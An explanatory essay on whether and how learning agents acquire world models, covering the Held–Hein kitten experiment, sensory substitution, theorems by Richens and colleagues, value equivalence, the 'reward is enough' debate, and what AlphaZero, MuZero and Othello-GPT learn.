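In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether animals need to move themselves in order to learn to use their eyes. They placed pairs of kittens in a lit drum with a striped wall for three hours a day. One kitten walked around in a harness. Bars and chains linked it to a small gondola that carried the other, so the passenger turned and travelled as the walker did and saw nearly the same things. Eight of the ten pairs had lived in complete darkness until the walker was strong enough to pull the gondola, at 8 to 12 weeks old.

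The walkers learned to stretch out their paws as an experimenter lowered them towards a table, and to blink at an approaching object, but the passengers did not. The experimenters also placed each kitten on a narrow bridge between a shallow drop and a deep one, both under glass. The walkers stepped to the shallow side in all twelve trials, while the passengers chose it about half the time. The passengers weren't blind, since their pupils reacted to light and their eyes followed moving objects. After two days of walking freely in a lit room, they passed the tests too.

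The experiment tested how well vision guided movement, which the walkers had practised and the passengers had not. It doesn't prove that perception requires action, though people often cite it as proof. A passenger's view changed only when its partner walked, whatever the passenger did with its own legs. It might have learned that its steps had no effect on what it saw, which was true in the gondola but not on the table.

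Richard Walk and other psychologists later proposed that attention explained part of the difference, since a kitten riding past unchanging stripes has little reason to look. They reported that kittens that stayed still but watched toy cars race around a track also learned to avoid the deep side. Walking may therefore not be the only way to get useful visual experience of depth.

The passengers could also still move their eyes. In a later progress report, Hein describes evidence that kittens can't learn to reach for things by sight until they can walk by sight. He suggests that eye movements come before both, as an inborn link between vision and movement. If so, none of the kittens only watched, and the experiment compared a wider range of actions with a narrower one.

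### Seeing with the skin of the back

Unlike kittens, people can describe what an unfamiliar input feels like. In the late 1960s the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues built a device that turned television pictures into touch. Active Archives' *A vision substitution system* includes a 1969 description of the device as a dental chair with 400 small vibrating points in its back, set 12 millimetres apart in a 20-by-20 grid. Six blind people took part. The user sat against the grid and aimed a camera with a zoom lens at objects on a table or around the room.

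Users could centre a white disc on the grid almost immediately by moving the camera. With practice, they could identify objects and people. *Sensory Substitution is Substitution* quotes the team's report that the information "seems to come from in front of the camera", and no longer from the vibrating points. Philosophers call this shift distal attribution. In early accounts of the project, users mostly felt patterns on their skin when the camera stayed still or someone else moved it. The review *Designing sensory-substitution devices* recommends active training for this reason.

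There are two explanations of why control of the camera matters. One is that users come to perceive the source as external only by learning how the stimulation varies with their own movements, much as the simulated organisms in the previous section learned about space. *Bodily Action and Distal Attribution in Sensory Substitution* (2018) argues instead that the brain infers the most likely cause of the stimulation, and that moving the camera yourself mainly provides information about where it is pointing relative to your body. You need this information to work out where an object is.

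The disagreement affects how to design a learner. If the benefit comes from the position signals, a passive system could get much of it from a camera that also reports its position and angle. If it comes from practice at controlling the camera, the learner would have to move the camera itself. The early reports don't show which view is right, because users who controlled the camera got both the practice and the signals.

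Control over a sensor also affects which observations are easy to get. Teng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing with the Hands*, put a camera on the user's hand instead of the forehead and displayed its image as electrical stimulation on the back of that hand. Users could inspect and handle objects with less crouching and leaning. The camera provided the same kind of data in both places, but a hand can point it behind a box more easily than a head can.

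### Learning to experiment by watching

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed that systems that learn only from recordings can still learn how to experiment. The paper argues that an agent can copy a two-stage strategy of intervening on every variable and then using the results to pursue a goal. If the agent follows the first stage in a new situation, it will collect the causal information that its training lacked.

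The test used networks of five variables, A to E, whose connections and connection strengths changed from one episode to the next. An expert program first set each variable in turn and observed the effects, then chose the action that would make a particular variable as large as possible. A neural network learned to imitate recordings of the expert, without ever acting during training. In all the recordings, D had no influence on E, even indirectly.

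The researchers then let the network act in episodes where D was the strongest influence on E, and it achieved close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched any of four other rules. One of these rules, repeating whichever action had produced the highest value of E, might also have done fairly well. Two others used only correlations. The network couldn't have memorized the link from D to E, so it must have used the results of its own experiments. Observation alone at test time was not enough.

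In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The network learned to experiment only on those five, even for combinations that had never appeared in the recordings.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. It had to work out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two of these properties, and it then had to choose experiments in a case where the answer was the third. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

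Explanations also helped when the rewards were ambiguous. In some training data, every rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so neither the scenes nor the rewards showed which property mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape when a different object was unique in each property, and those trained on explanations about texture chose by texture.

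These results don't contradict the theorem about observational data, because the recordings included an expert's interventions and their results. Lampinen and colleagues point out that data from an experiment are still interventional for someone who only reads about it. Much of what language models train on, such as scientific papers and accounts of someone fixing a program, describes people acting and finding out what happens. Videos of people at work contain similar information, and a later section covers robots that learn from them first.

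A recording may leave out the reason a person acted, as when the cleaner presses the switch on hearing the fan. The learner then can't tell whether the press or the hidden reason caused the result. An agent that presses the switch at random times avoids this problem, because its presses have no hidden reason. By experimenting, it can also learn from the situations its own mistakes lead to, which an expert's recordings may never show. Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to produce more robust strategies for this reason. Their tests also used small networks of variables without feedback loops, with exactly one input and one action per variable, so someone had already chosen the variables.

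### Things the agent can't reach or can't undo

A robot can see many things in a building that it can never affect. Suppose it can see through a window that the car park barrier rises whenever a lamp flashes. It can learn to predict the barrier very well, but it can't learn by watching whether the lamp triggers the barrier or a guard's button operates both. A world model only has to cover the agent's own actions, and none of the robot's actions reaches the car park, so in one sense it loses nothing. But if an engineer gives the robot control of the lamp, it won't know whether flashing the lamp will open the barrier, however accurate its predictions have been. The same problem arises if someone else interferes with the lamp. A later section covers agents that have to cope with such changes.

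Irreversible actions cause a different problem. Easwaran explains that Rivest and Schapire had to assume the robot can return from every state, because otherwise an experiment could get stuck in one part of the machine. If the lobby had a third door to a yard with no way back in, a robot that tried it on the first day might learn everything about the yard and nothing more about the storerooms. It could not learn beforehand that the door was one-way unless it got that information from a sign, a designer or a recording of another robot.

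An action can prevent an agent from repeating an experiment even if it leaves the agent free to move. Suppose the robot's first press of the corridor switch blows a fuse. If the fan came on before the fuse blew, the probability of wiring A is 0.9, and a second press can't raise it to 0.99. Pearl describes a similar problem in medical trials, where doctors can't give a patient a drug and then observe how the same patient would have fared without it. They can compare groups of similar patients instead. If the building had many corridors with the same wiring, the robot could run the test once in each, though every test would blow a fuse.

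## When does pursuing a goal force an agent to learn a model?

Suppose the office robot is rewarded only for keeping one room at 20 °C. It has a camera, an arm and years to experiment safely, so it doesn't lack information or opportunities to learn. It would still have no reason to learn most of what it sees. Training would favour counting the people in the room, because they give off heat, but not learning their names, what they are working on or which shelf would hold twenty kilos. If it did learn any of these other facts, its mistakes about them wouldn't affect its reward, so training wouldn't correct them.

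Richens and colleagues prove that an agent must contain accurate estimates of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals. This is the most general result so far on which goals an agent needs a model to pursue well.

### Reading probabilities from choices

The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. The transition probabilities never change, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it has at least two actions. Its policy takes the history and a goal as inputs, so we can give the agent a new task without retraining it.

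The simplest goals are to bring about some state or action now, at the next step or eventually. Richens and colleagues combine these into larger goals in two ways. A sequence requires several simple goals in order, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher. An either-or goal can be met by completing any one of several sequences, such as a maintenance robot either repairing a machine or fetching an engineer. The depth n of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

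The failure rate δ limits how far an agent may fall short of the best possible policy. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest chance any policy could achieve. If δ = 0.1 and the best policy for a goal succeeds 10% of the time, the agent must succeed at least 9% of the time.

To see how such an agent's choices reveal its model, suppose the robot has a 70% chance of opening a sticking door each time it pushes. We give it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. Both require ten pushes, but the door must open at most k times in one and more than k times in the other. The robot must choose between them with its first action, for example by turning left for one and right for the other.

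| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most 8 |

As k rises, the better option switches at k = 7. If the door opened only half the time, it would switch at k = 5. We can therefore use the value of k at the switch to estimate the probability that the door opens as (k − ½)/10, which gives 0.65 here. A robot with δ = 0.1 must also switch at 7, because on either side of the switch the worse option is much less than 90% as likely to succeed as the better one. With δ = 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8. We don't need to watch the robot push the door, because its first action shows which option it has chosen.

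We can repeat this procedure for every state, action and outcome. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ of each true probability P then satisfies:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each push adds two to the depth, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the result, and the first action adds one more. Ten pushes therefore make a goal of depth 21. For a door that opens half the time, the bound gives:

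| Depth n | Pushes | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 0.9 | 0.07 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must contain an accurate model if it does so on long enough goals. This condition is demanding because it applies to every goal. If the agent always fails at even one of them, δ = 1 and the bound allows any error in the model.

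The bound is also loose for rare events. If the door jams once in every hundred pushes, an agent with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 can be wrong about the probability of a jam by up to 0.015. This is more than the true probability of 0.01, so the agent might contain no information that the door ever jams.

### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

Richens and colleagues' second theorem shows that only long goals force an agent to learn a model. Suppose one button lights the corridor with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.8. A robot that has to light the corridor at once should press the first button. The first button would still be the better choice if the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1, so we can tell from the robot's choice which button is more reliable, but not how reliable either one is.

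The theorem covers agents that are optimal at every goal they must achieve immediately after their first action. Knowing all of such an agent's choices would not let us bound any single transition probability. The proof uses an environment where every action has the same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so any set of choices is compatible with any value. The ten-push goals avoid this problem because the agent must compare the number of openings with a fixed threshold, instead of comparing one action with another.

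An agent can therefore react perfectly from moment to moment without a world model, much as a constant response can satisfy Conant and Ashby's regulator theorem.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of data, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them.

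The procedure still worked. For agents trained for 10,000 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 with goals of up to depth 10 and 0.034 with goals of up to depth 50. Deeper goals then made little difference, and the error was still 0.031 at depth 600. For agents trained for only 500 steps, the error never fell below about 0.155, because deeper goals can't recover knowledge that an agent doesn't have. The researchers also compared agents by the greatest depth at which their average failure rate stayed within 4%. The error fell roughly as one over the square root of that depth, so agents that could handle goals four times as deep had about half the error.

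All these agents learned an explicit model and planned with it, though the extraction procedure had access only to their choices. The experiment therefore supports the extraction method. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model ends up containing one, so only the proof supports that claim.

### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. The condition is needed because an agent that tosses a coin always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, though its choices carry no information about the door. The two options in the door goal have chances of success that add up to one, so this agent succeeds half the time.

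For agents that don't choose at random, Cifuentes shows that much simpler goals are enough. Suppose a door opens only 20% of the time, and the robot can aim either for an opening on its first push or for a run of failures. It should choose the failures if the run is seven pushes long, which has a 21% chance, but the opening if the run is eight pushes long, which has a 17% chance. If the robot is optimal, we can infer from these two choices alone that the door's chance of opening is between about 18.8% and 20.4%.

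The theorem also holds when states are hidden, even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals have no deadline, so a robot that wanders at random will eventually push the door ten times. The number of openings depends only on the door, so the robot only needs to get its first choice right. To do so, it must already contain the right probabilities, which it couldn't have learned from observations that never change. They would have to come from its designers, or from a reward that depended on the hidden state and so acted as another sensor. The theorem concerns what a successful agent contains, and doesn't guarantee that an agent with a given interface could become successful.

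As Cifuentes points out, this odd result depends on defining goals by the true states. If the goals concern only observations, an optimal agent may not need the true probabilities. The one-bit thermostat, for example, could produce any achievable pattern of readings without knowing whether it was in a room or a tank. It would model the environment as it appears through its interface.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, works out what goals about observations do require. Each goal is a bet on what the agent will observe if it carries out a given series of actions. Suppose one side of the bet wins with probability ½ + m and the other with probability ½ − m. If the agent picks the worse side with probability w, it falls short of the best possible success rate by the fraction:

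δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

Suppose the robot has a 90% chance of finding an extinguisher to its left after one history and a 10% chance after another, so m = 0.4 in both cases. If its shortfall on each bet is at most 0.1, it can pick the worse side at most 11% of the time. If its memory were the same after both histories, it would bet on the left equally often after each, so its two error rates would add up to 100%. Its memory must therefore differ between the two histories. If the chances were 51% and 49%, even the wrong bet would have a shortfall of less than 0.1, so the robot could treat the histories alike.

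Nayebi's results require the shortfall to be low only on average, and they apply to agents that choose at random. The results don't recover the hidden transition probabilities, because different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations.

### Changes in the environment

The agents discussed so far face new goals in an environment that stays the same. Other agents must keep performing a task well when the environment changes. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that any agent that does this across a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment, whatever its design or training.

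Suppose the robot has to announce when the car park barrier from the previous section is about to rise. On normal days it can rely on the lamp, which flashes before every rise. Then an electrician tests the lamp by hand, and someone tells the robot. If the lamp triggers the barrier, the robot should still announce a rise at each flash, but if a guard's button operates both, it should ignore the electrician's flashes. A robot that can do the job on both kinds of day must have information about the wiring.

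The same robot could pursue any achievable goal in the unchanged building without that information, because its actions don't affect the lamp. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

Even a perfect model of every action's effects doesn't always tell an agent what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose pushing a door works 70% of the time and so does pulling it. When pushing fails, pulling might always have failed too, or it might always have worked. Both possibilities fit the percentages. Nayebi shows that an agent therefore doesn't need this counterfactual knowledge to succeed at prediction goals.

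### Brooks and the case against models

In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model. According to Richens and colleagues, he proposed that all intelligent behaviour could emerge from loops of perception and action, without explicit representations. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), Harwood, Faustino and Altair explain that he was arguing against programs whose engineers had designed such representations by hand.

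Brooks's slogan that "the world is its own best model" works well for the present state of the world, but less well for the results of actions a robot hasn't taken. A robot that can look at the table doesn't need to remember where the mug is. But it can't see whether an empty shelf will hold twenty kilos.

Richens and colleagues accept that later developments have largely supported Brooks, since agents without explicit models can now perform a wide range of tasks. But they reply that such agents must contain implicit models if they meet the theorem's conditions. This is compatible with Brooks's position because, as Harwood and colleagues point out, an argument against representations designed by engineers does not settle whether successful systems rely on implicit ones.

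The theorem is also about the information in an agent's policy, and doesn't require the agent to plan. An enormous table that listed the right first action for every history and goal would encode the transition probabilities, because we could read them off with the door procedure, even though a robot that followed the table would never predict anything. Richens and colleagues say that they neither prove that an agent uses its model nor make deeper claims about what it knows.

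Whether to build agents with explicit models remains in dispute. Richens and colleagues argue that if a general agent has to learn a model anyway, the difficulty of learning one is no longer a reason to do without an explicit model. They add that explicit models make planning easier and can reduce the data an agent needs. But an agent might still learn the same information more easily by practising many tasks than by training a separate predictor.

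### What a single reward requires

The theorem requires a large number of goals, but most reinforcement learners have only one reward. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome, and testing each with up to 50 pushes could involve 100,000 either-or goals.

Harwood and colleagues calculate how much information about the environment is contained in a policy that is optimal for a single reward. They assume that the agent sees the full state and that, before we learn its policy, all sets of transition probabilities are equally likely. Under these assumptions, the number of bits the policy contains is the number of states times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions, or about 46 bits for 20 states and 5 actions.

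The proof relies on symmetry. There are 5²⁰ possible policies, each assigning one action to every state. Swapping the effects of two actions in some state turns an environment where one policy is optimal into an equally likely environment where another is optimal. All the policies are therefore equally likely to be optimal, so learning which one is optimal provides log₂ 5²⁰ bits. This holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state, whether the agent maximises a discounted sum, a total over a fixed period or a long-run average.

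A full model of this environment contains 1,900 independent probabilities. Recording only whether each one is above or below its median would take 1,900 bits, so the policy's 46 bits can't come close to specifying them all. An agent might learn more than can be inferred from its policy, but optimal behaviour for one reward doesn't require it to.

An agent that plans with an explicit model can also leave out most of the world. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argues that an agent with limited capacity should use it for what helps it estimate future reward. Such estimates rely on the Bellman update, which calculates the value of a state from the immediate reward and the values of the states that might follow. If the policy chooses action a in state s, the update is:

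new v(s) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′), summed over the possible next states s′

Two models are value equivalent, for given sets of policies and value functions, if they always produce the same updates. Suppose opening a window is equally likely to bring the room to 18 °C or 22 °C, and both states have a value of 5 because both are two degrees from the target. The expected value of the next state is 5. A model that always predicts 18 °C gives the same expected value, although its prediction is wrong half the time. So does a model that omits the people's names and the colour of the carpet, if neither affects the reward.

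Adding more value functions exposes the errors. If a second function gives 18 °C a value of 2 and 22 °C a value of 6, the correct expected value is 4, but the false model gives 2. At the extreme, we could include every possible function. For each state, one of them has a value of 1 there and 0 everywhere else, so its expected value is the probability of that state. Only a model with the right probabilities would give the correct expected value for every function. Having many goals has a similar effect in Richens and colleagues' theorem, since each goal can expose errors that the others don't.

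Grimm's experiments illustrate the benefits of value-equivalent models over models trained to match the data as closely as possible. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) points out that older methods train a model without regard to how it will be used, so some of the effort may go into modeling irrelevant parts of the environment. Grimm argues that value equivalence also explains the success of several programs that learn to plan, including MuZero, whose learned model the next section examines.

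*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives another reason why a single task may not require a world model. Computation can't add information, so a decision based on a model's prediction can be no better than the best decision possible from the model's inputs. A system that predicts the reward directly from the same inputs has the same limit. But this result compares decision rules with the same information, not networks of the same size. Learning to predict observations may still help an agent reach that limit sooner, since rewards carry few bits.

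### Is reward enough?

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) are much more optimistic about what a single reward can produce. In *Reward is enough*, they propose that we can understand intelligence, including knowledge, perception and language, as serving to maximise reward. They also conjecture that an agent that learns effectively by trial and error would develop general intelligence in a rich enough environment.

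Silver and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. To do very well, it would have to recognize dirty utensils in clutter and glare, handle them without damage and remember where they are. It might also predict messes by listening to conversations, and persuade children to make fewer of them. Silver and colleagues expect many other rewards to require similar abilities, so they think the exact choice of reward may not matter much.

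The robot that keeps one room at 20 °C can succeed without learning a model of the world because its task is so easy. If it had to keep the whole building comfortable for ten years, despite boiler failures and disputes over the windows, it would have a reason to learn about boilers and people. That knowledge would help only if the robot could act on it, for example by ordering parts or talking to the occupants. Silver and colleagues count an agent's sensors and actuators as part of its environment, so a "rich environment" in their sense already includes a suitable interface.

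Harwood and colleagues' formula partly supports this view. If an environment has 40 states instead of 20, a policy that is optimal for one reward contains 93 bits of information about the environment instead of 46. But the number of independent probabilities grows from 1,900 to 7,800, so the policy contains a smaller share of the information about the environment. In a very rich environment, a single reward might therefore require a lot of knowledge and still leave out most of the world. Silver and colleagues similarly say that the knowledge an agent might need in such an environment far exceeds its capacity.

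TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) criticises the hypothesis as too vague. It objects that Silver and colleagues offer no specific evidence and repeatedly assert that reward is enough because known solutions are consistent with the hypothesis. The criticism is partly fair, since a suitable reward can be found for any behaviour after the fact. Silver and colleagues anticipate this problem and make the stronger claim that simple rewards chosen for practical purposes will produce these abilities as a side effect. That claim is falsifiable, but a list of abilities that would help a kitchen robot isn't evidence that training would produce them.

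*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) argues against reducing reward to a single number. An alternative is a vector reward, which keeps a separate score for each objective and would change what an agent has to model. A robot that receives one fixed score for comfort and cost together needs to predict only that score. If it receives a separate score for each, and their relative importance can change, it has to predict both.

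Silver and colleagues' most concrete evidence is AlphaZero, a program that received +1 for winning a game, −1 for losing and nothing before the end. In Go, it discovered new openings and learned to balance attack and defence without being rewarded directly for either. Silver and colleagues call Go a simple environment and argue that richer ones could produce further abilities in the same way.

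## What does a system that masters chess or Go learn about?

AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, and within a day it was stronger than the best existing programs. We can start to see what such a program learns about by looking at its inputs and outputs.

### Boards in, moves out

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero's interface in full. For chess, the neural network receives a stack of 119 grids, each eight squares by eight. Each position takes 14 grids: six mark the player's own pieces, one grid for each type, six mark the opponent's, and two record repetitions. The stack covers the current position and the seven before it, which makes 112 grids. The other seven give the player's colour, the number of moves so far, the four castling rights,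 and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. For Go, the network receives 17 grids of 19 by 19.

For chess, the network outputs 4,672 move probabilities, one for each of 73 kinds of move from each of the 64 squares, and a value, a single number that estimates the result of the game. For Go, it outputs 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing, and a value.

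AlphaZero doesn't play the network's favourite move straight away. It first runs a tree search of 800 simulations, in which the probabilities determine which moves to try and the values rate the positions they lead to. After the game, training moves the value v towards the actual result z, and the move probabilities p towards the proportions π in which the search tried each move. It does so by reducing:

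(z − v)² − Σ π_a log p_a, summed over the possible moves a

Training also slightly penalizes large weights. The network started with random weights and trained on 44 million games of chess, which 5,000 processors generated in nine hours.

AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game, which its designers supplied in code. The code works out the position after any move, lists the legal moves, and determines when a game is over and who has won. So AlphaZero had a perfect model of how the board responds to a move before it played its first game. The designers also matched the network's layout to the board, scaled the random exploration to the typical number of legal moves, and set a maximum length for games.

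The rules also determine the best move in every position, although nobody can calculate it. Playing the 44 million games therefore gave AlphaZero no information about chess that the rules didn't already contain, but it made that information usable, just as calculating k and c made the information in the thermostat's counts usable.

### Learning the rules by playing

MuZero does without the simulator. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced it with three learned functions:

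- Representation: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t) turns the observations so far into a hidden state, a long list of numbers.
- Dynamics: (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k−1}, a^k) predicts the reward and the next hidden state after an imagined action.
- Prediction: (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k) gives move probabilities and a value for that hidden state.

To train its networks, MuZero takes a stretch of a real game, computes the hidden state at the start, and applies the next five moves that the players made. It compares the predicted rewards, values and move probabilities with the rewards received, the later results and the moves its searches chose. The hidden state doesn't have to describe the board and can leave out whatever doesn't affect these predictions, which is the idea behind value equivalence.

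AlphaZero's search uses the rules to update the position, exclude illegal moves and stop when the game is over. The only help MuZero's search gets from the rules is a list of the legal moves in the real position. It may consider illegal moves in imagined positions, but the network soon learns to give hardly any probability to moves that never occur in its games. The search may also continue past checkmate, so MuZero's training includes examples in which the result stays the same after the game ends.

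MuZero's board inputs are similar to AlphaZero's, except that for chess it receives the last 100 positions instead of eight. A draw can depend on whether the last fifty moves by each player included a capture or a pawn move, so eight positions aren't always enough to predict one. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. Reinforcement learning can therefore learn how an environment works from only boards, moves and results, although the environment here was still a board game.

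### Why nothing else gets in

We can prove that self-play teaches such a system nothing about the rest of the world. Let R be the rules, D the design of the program and its training, and U the random numbers that set its initial weights and vary its moves. The trained system T is a function of these three:

T = F(R, D, U)

Let W be everything else about the world. If the random numbers are independent of W, then for any fixed rules and design the data-processing inequality gives:

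I(T; W | R, D) ≤ I(U; W | R, D) = 0

The argument doesn't depend on the size of the network or the length of its training. If the office building had one more floor, the same program with the same random numbers would have ended up with the same weights.

The condition that R and D are fixed matters because the designers live in the world and their choices reflect it. Someone who found AlphaZero on an old disk could infer that its makers liked two-player games and perhaps, from the limit on game length, that they wanted games to end in a reasonable time. But training can't add to this information. If the rules and the code fit into 100 kilobytes, the trained network can contain at most 800,000 bits of information about the rest of the world, even if it has billions of parameters. In practice it would contain far less, because most of the code is about chess and arithmetic.

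The random numbers used in training could also carry information about the real world into the network. Many programs set the seed of their random number generator from the computer's clock, which would leave a scrambled trace of the starting time in every weight. A 32-bit seed can carry at most 32 bits about the time, and those bits don't help the network play chess.

AlphaZero found the openings that people favour because the rules of chess make those openings good, not because it learned about human habits. Silver and colleagues list the 12 openings that people play most often, and AlphaZero discovered every one of them and played it frequently during its training. People and AlphaZero found them separately, but the rules are a common cause, like a timer that controls both a light and a fan. An ideal reasoner who already knew the rules would learn nothing about people from AlphaZero's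 games. The rest of us can't work out all the consequences of the rules, so we might reasonably use the openings AlphaZero plays most to guess what strong human players do.

### What AlphaZero's network contains

AlphaZero learns a great deal about chess, much of it familiar to chess players. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers or formulas that predict a given fact from a network's internal activity. They defined each concept as a function of the position, such as whether a player has both bishops, how freely the pieces can move, or the score that the chess program Stockfish 8 gives the position. At many points in training, they fitted a weighted sum of each layer's 16,384 activations to each concept. For most concepts they used 100,000 positions from human games, which AlphaZero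 had never trained on, and tested the fit on new positions.

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" uses r² to measure how accurately numerical concepts can be predicted from the network's activations. An r² of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means one no better than always guessing the average. For Stockfish's score, r² was very low early in training and began to climb after about 16,000 training steps. From 64,000 steps on, it was above 0.75 in layer 10 of the network's 20 layers. Many other concepts began to appear at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of openings was also changing quickly. A second training run gave nearly the same results.

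The researchers also used sets of human concepts to predict the value AlphaZero assigns to a position. Early in training, this value depended mainly on which side had more pieces. King safety and piece mobility became important much later.

Some of the probes suggest that the network looks ahead even without the search. One tested whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and its accuracy rose from layer to layer. To encode such a threat, the network has to compute at least one of the opponent's possible moves and its consequences.

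What a network needs to learn depends on what the rest of the program already does. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions in which the probes' predicted score differed most from Stockfish's. In all 12 positions where the prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's search continues until an exchange of pieces is over, so its scoring formula can ignore a capture that is about to happen. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to allow for the capture.

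The probes could barely detect a few concepts, including the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. Either the network doesn't represent these concepts or it does so in a form that such simple probes can't detect. McGrath and colleagues also acknowledge that a successful probe shows only a correlation. The network might encode only something that usually accompanies the concept, or it might encode the concept without using it.

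*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people lack. The researchers extracted candidates from its internal activity and kept those that they could teach to another program and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. They gave four of the world's best grandmasters puzzles illustrating each concept, along with AlphaZero's solutions, and the grandmasters did better on test positions afterwards. Four players are a small sample, and practice alone may have helped. Still, the result suggests that a system in a closed environment can discover things that are new to experts, as long as they are about the game.

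### A board made of move names

AlphaZero receives a picture of the board, so it is perhaps unsurprising that its network encodes what is on it. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a small language model that receives only the list of moves so far in a game of Othello. In Othello, a player who encloses a line of the opponent's discs turns them over to their own colour. Each move is given as an arbitrary symbol for one of 60 squares, so it carries at most about 5.9 bits. The model's task is to predict a legal next move. It isn't a reinforcement learner, but it lets us test whether a list of moves is enough to recover a board the model never sees.

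The network almost always predicts legal moves. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two ways it could do this, by relying on surface patterns in the lists of moves or by keeping track of the board. The 2022 experiments suggested that it keeps track of the board. A probe could read the state of each square from the network's activity, and when the researchers altered that activity as if a disc had changed, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This is stronger evidence than the AlphaZero probes provide, because it shows that the network uses the information about the board.

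The original probes worked only if they were small neural networks. Plain weighted sums did poorly, so the probes might have been computing part of the board state themselves instead of just reading it from the model. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found why weighted sums did poorly. Othello-GPT encodes discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's. To recover a disc's color, a probe must combine the disc with the turn in a way that no weighted sum can. Weighted sums worked well when the researchers used them to predict "mine", "yours" or "empty". According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), they work even on a single-layer version of Othello-GPT.

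*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeats the test with seven families of language models and reports more direct evidence that such models learn the layout of the board.

Researchers still disagree about how the network computes the board. Some think it has learned something like the rules of Othello. Others think it has learned many local rules that each cover a few squares, such as "if someone has just played here and that neighbour is occupied, the discs between them change colour". *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) searches for individual neurons that behave like such rules. It also describes the network as first updating its board and then picking out the legal moves.

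The two views are compatible, since a network could use many local rules to track the board accurately. If the rules together cover every case, they amount to a world model of the game. But a collection of local rules might fail in some unusual positions where a general procedure would still work.

### Where the models break down

MuZero's model has gaps of this kind. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained agents on three simple tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. They gave each agent's model sequences of actions and compared the total reward it predicted with the true total. Predictions for one or two steps were almost perfect, but the errors grew with each further step. The errors were also larger for sequences that the agent would rarely choose.

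The researchers then let the search explore all actions equally, instead of starting from those the network rated highest. With the learned model, this search did much worse at balancing the pole than the same search with the true dynamics, and it failed completely at the other two tasks. They conclude that the network's ratings save time and also keep the search among actions for which the model is fairly accurate.

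In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained an extra network to turn MuZero's hidden states back into images. In nine-by-nine Go and in Gomoku, a game of five in a row, the reconstructed boards were accurate for the first few imagined moves but blurred after 20. The reconstructions of Atari games were worse, and the ball in Breakout was often missing. MuZero trains on only five imagined steps at a time, so it's understandable that later ones drift. An ordinary MuZero network might keep less information about the board, because here the extra network's errors counted in the training, which favoured hidden states that described the board.

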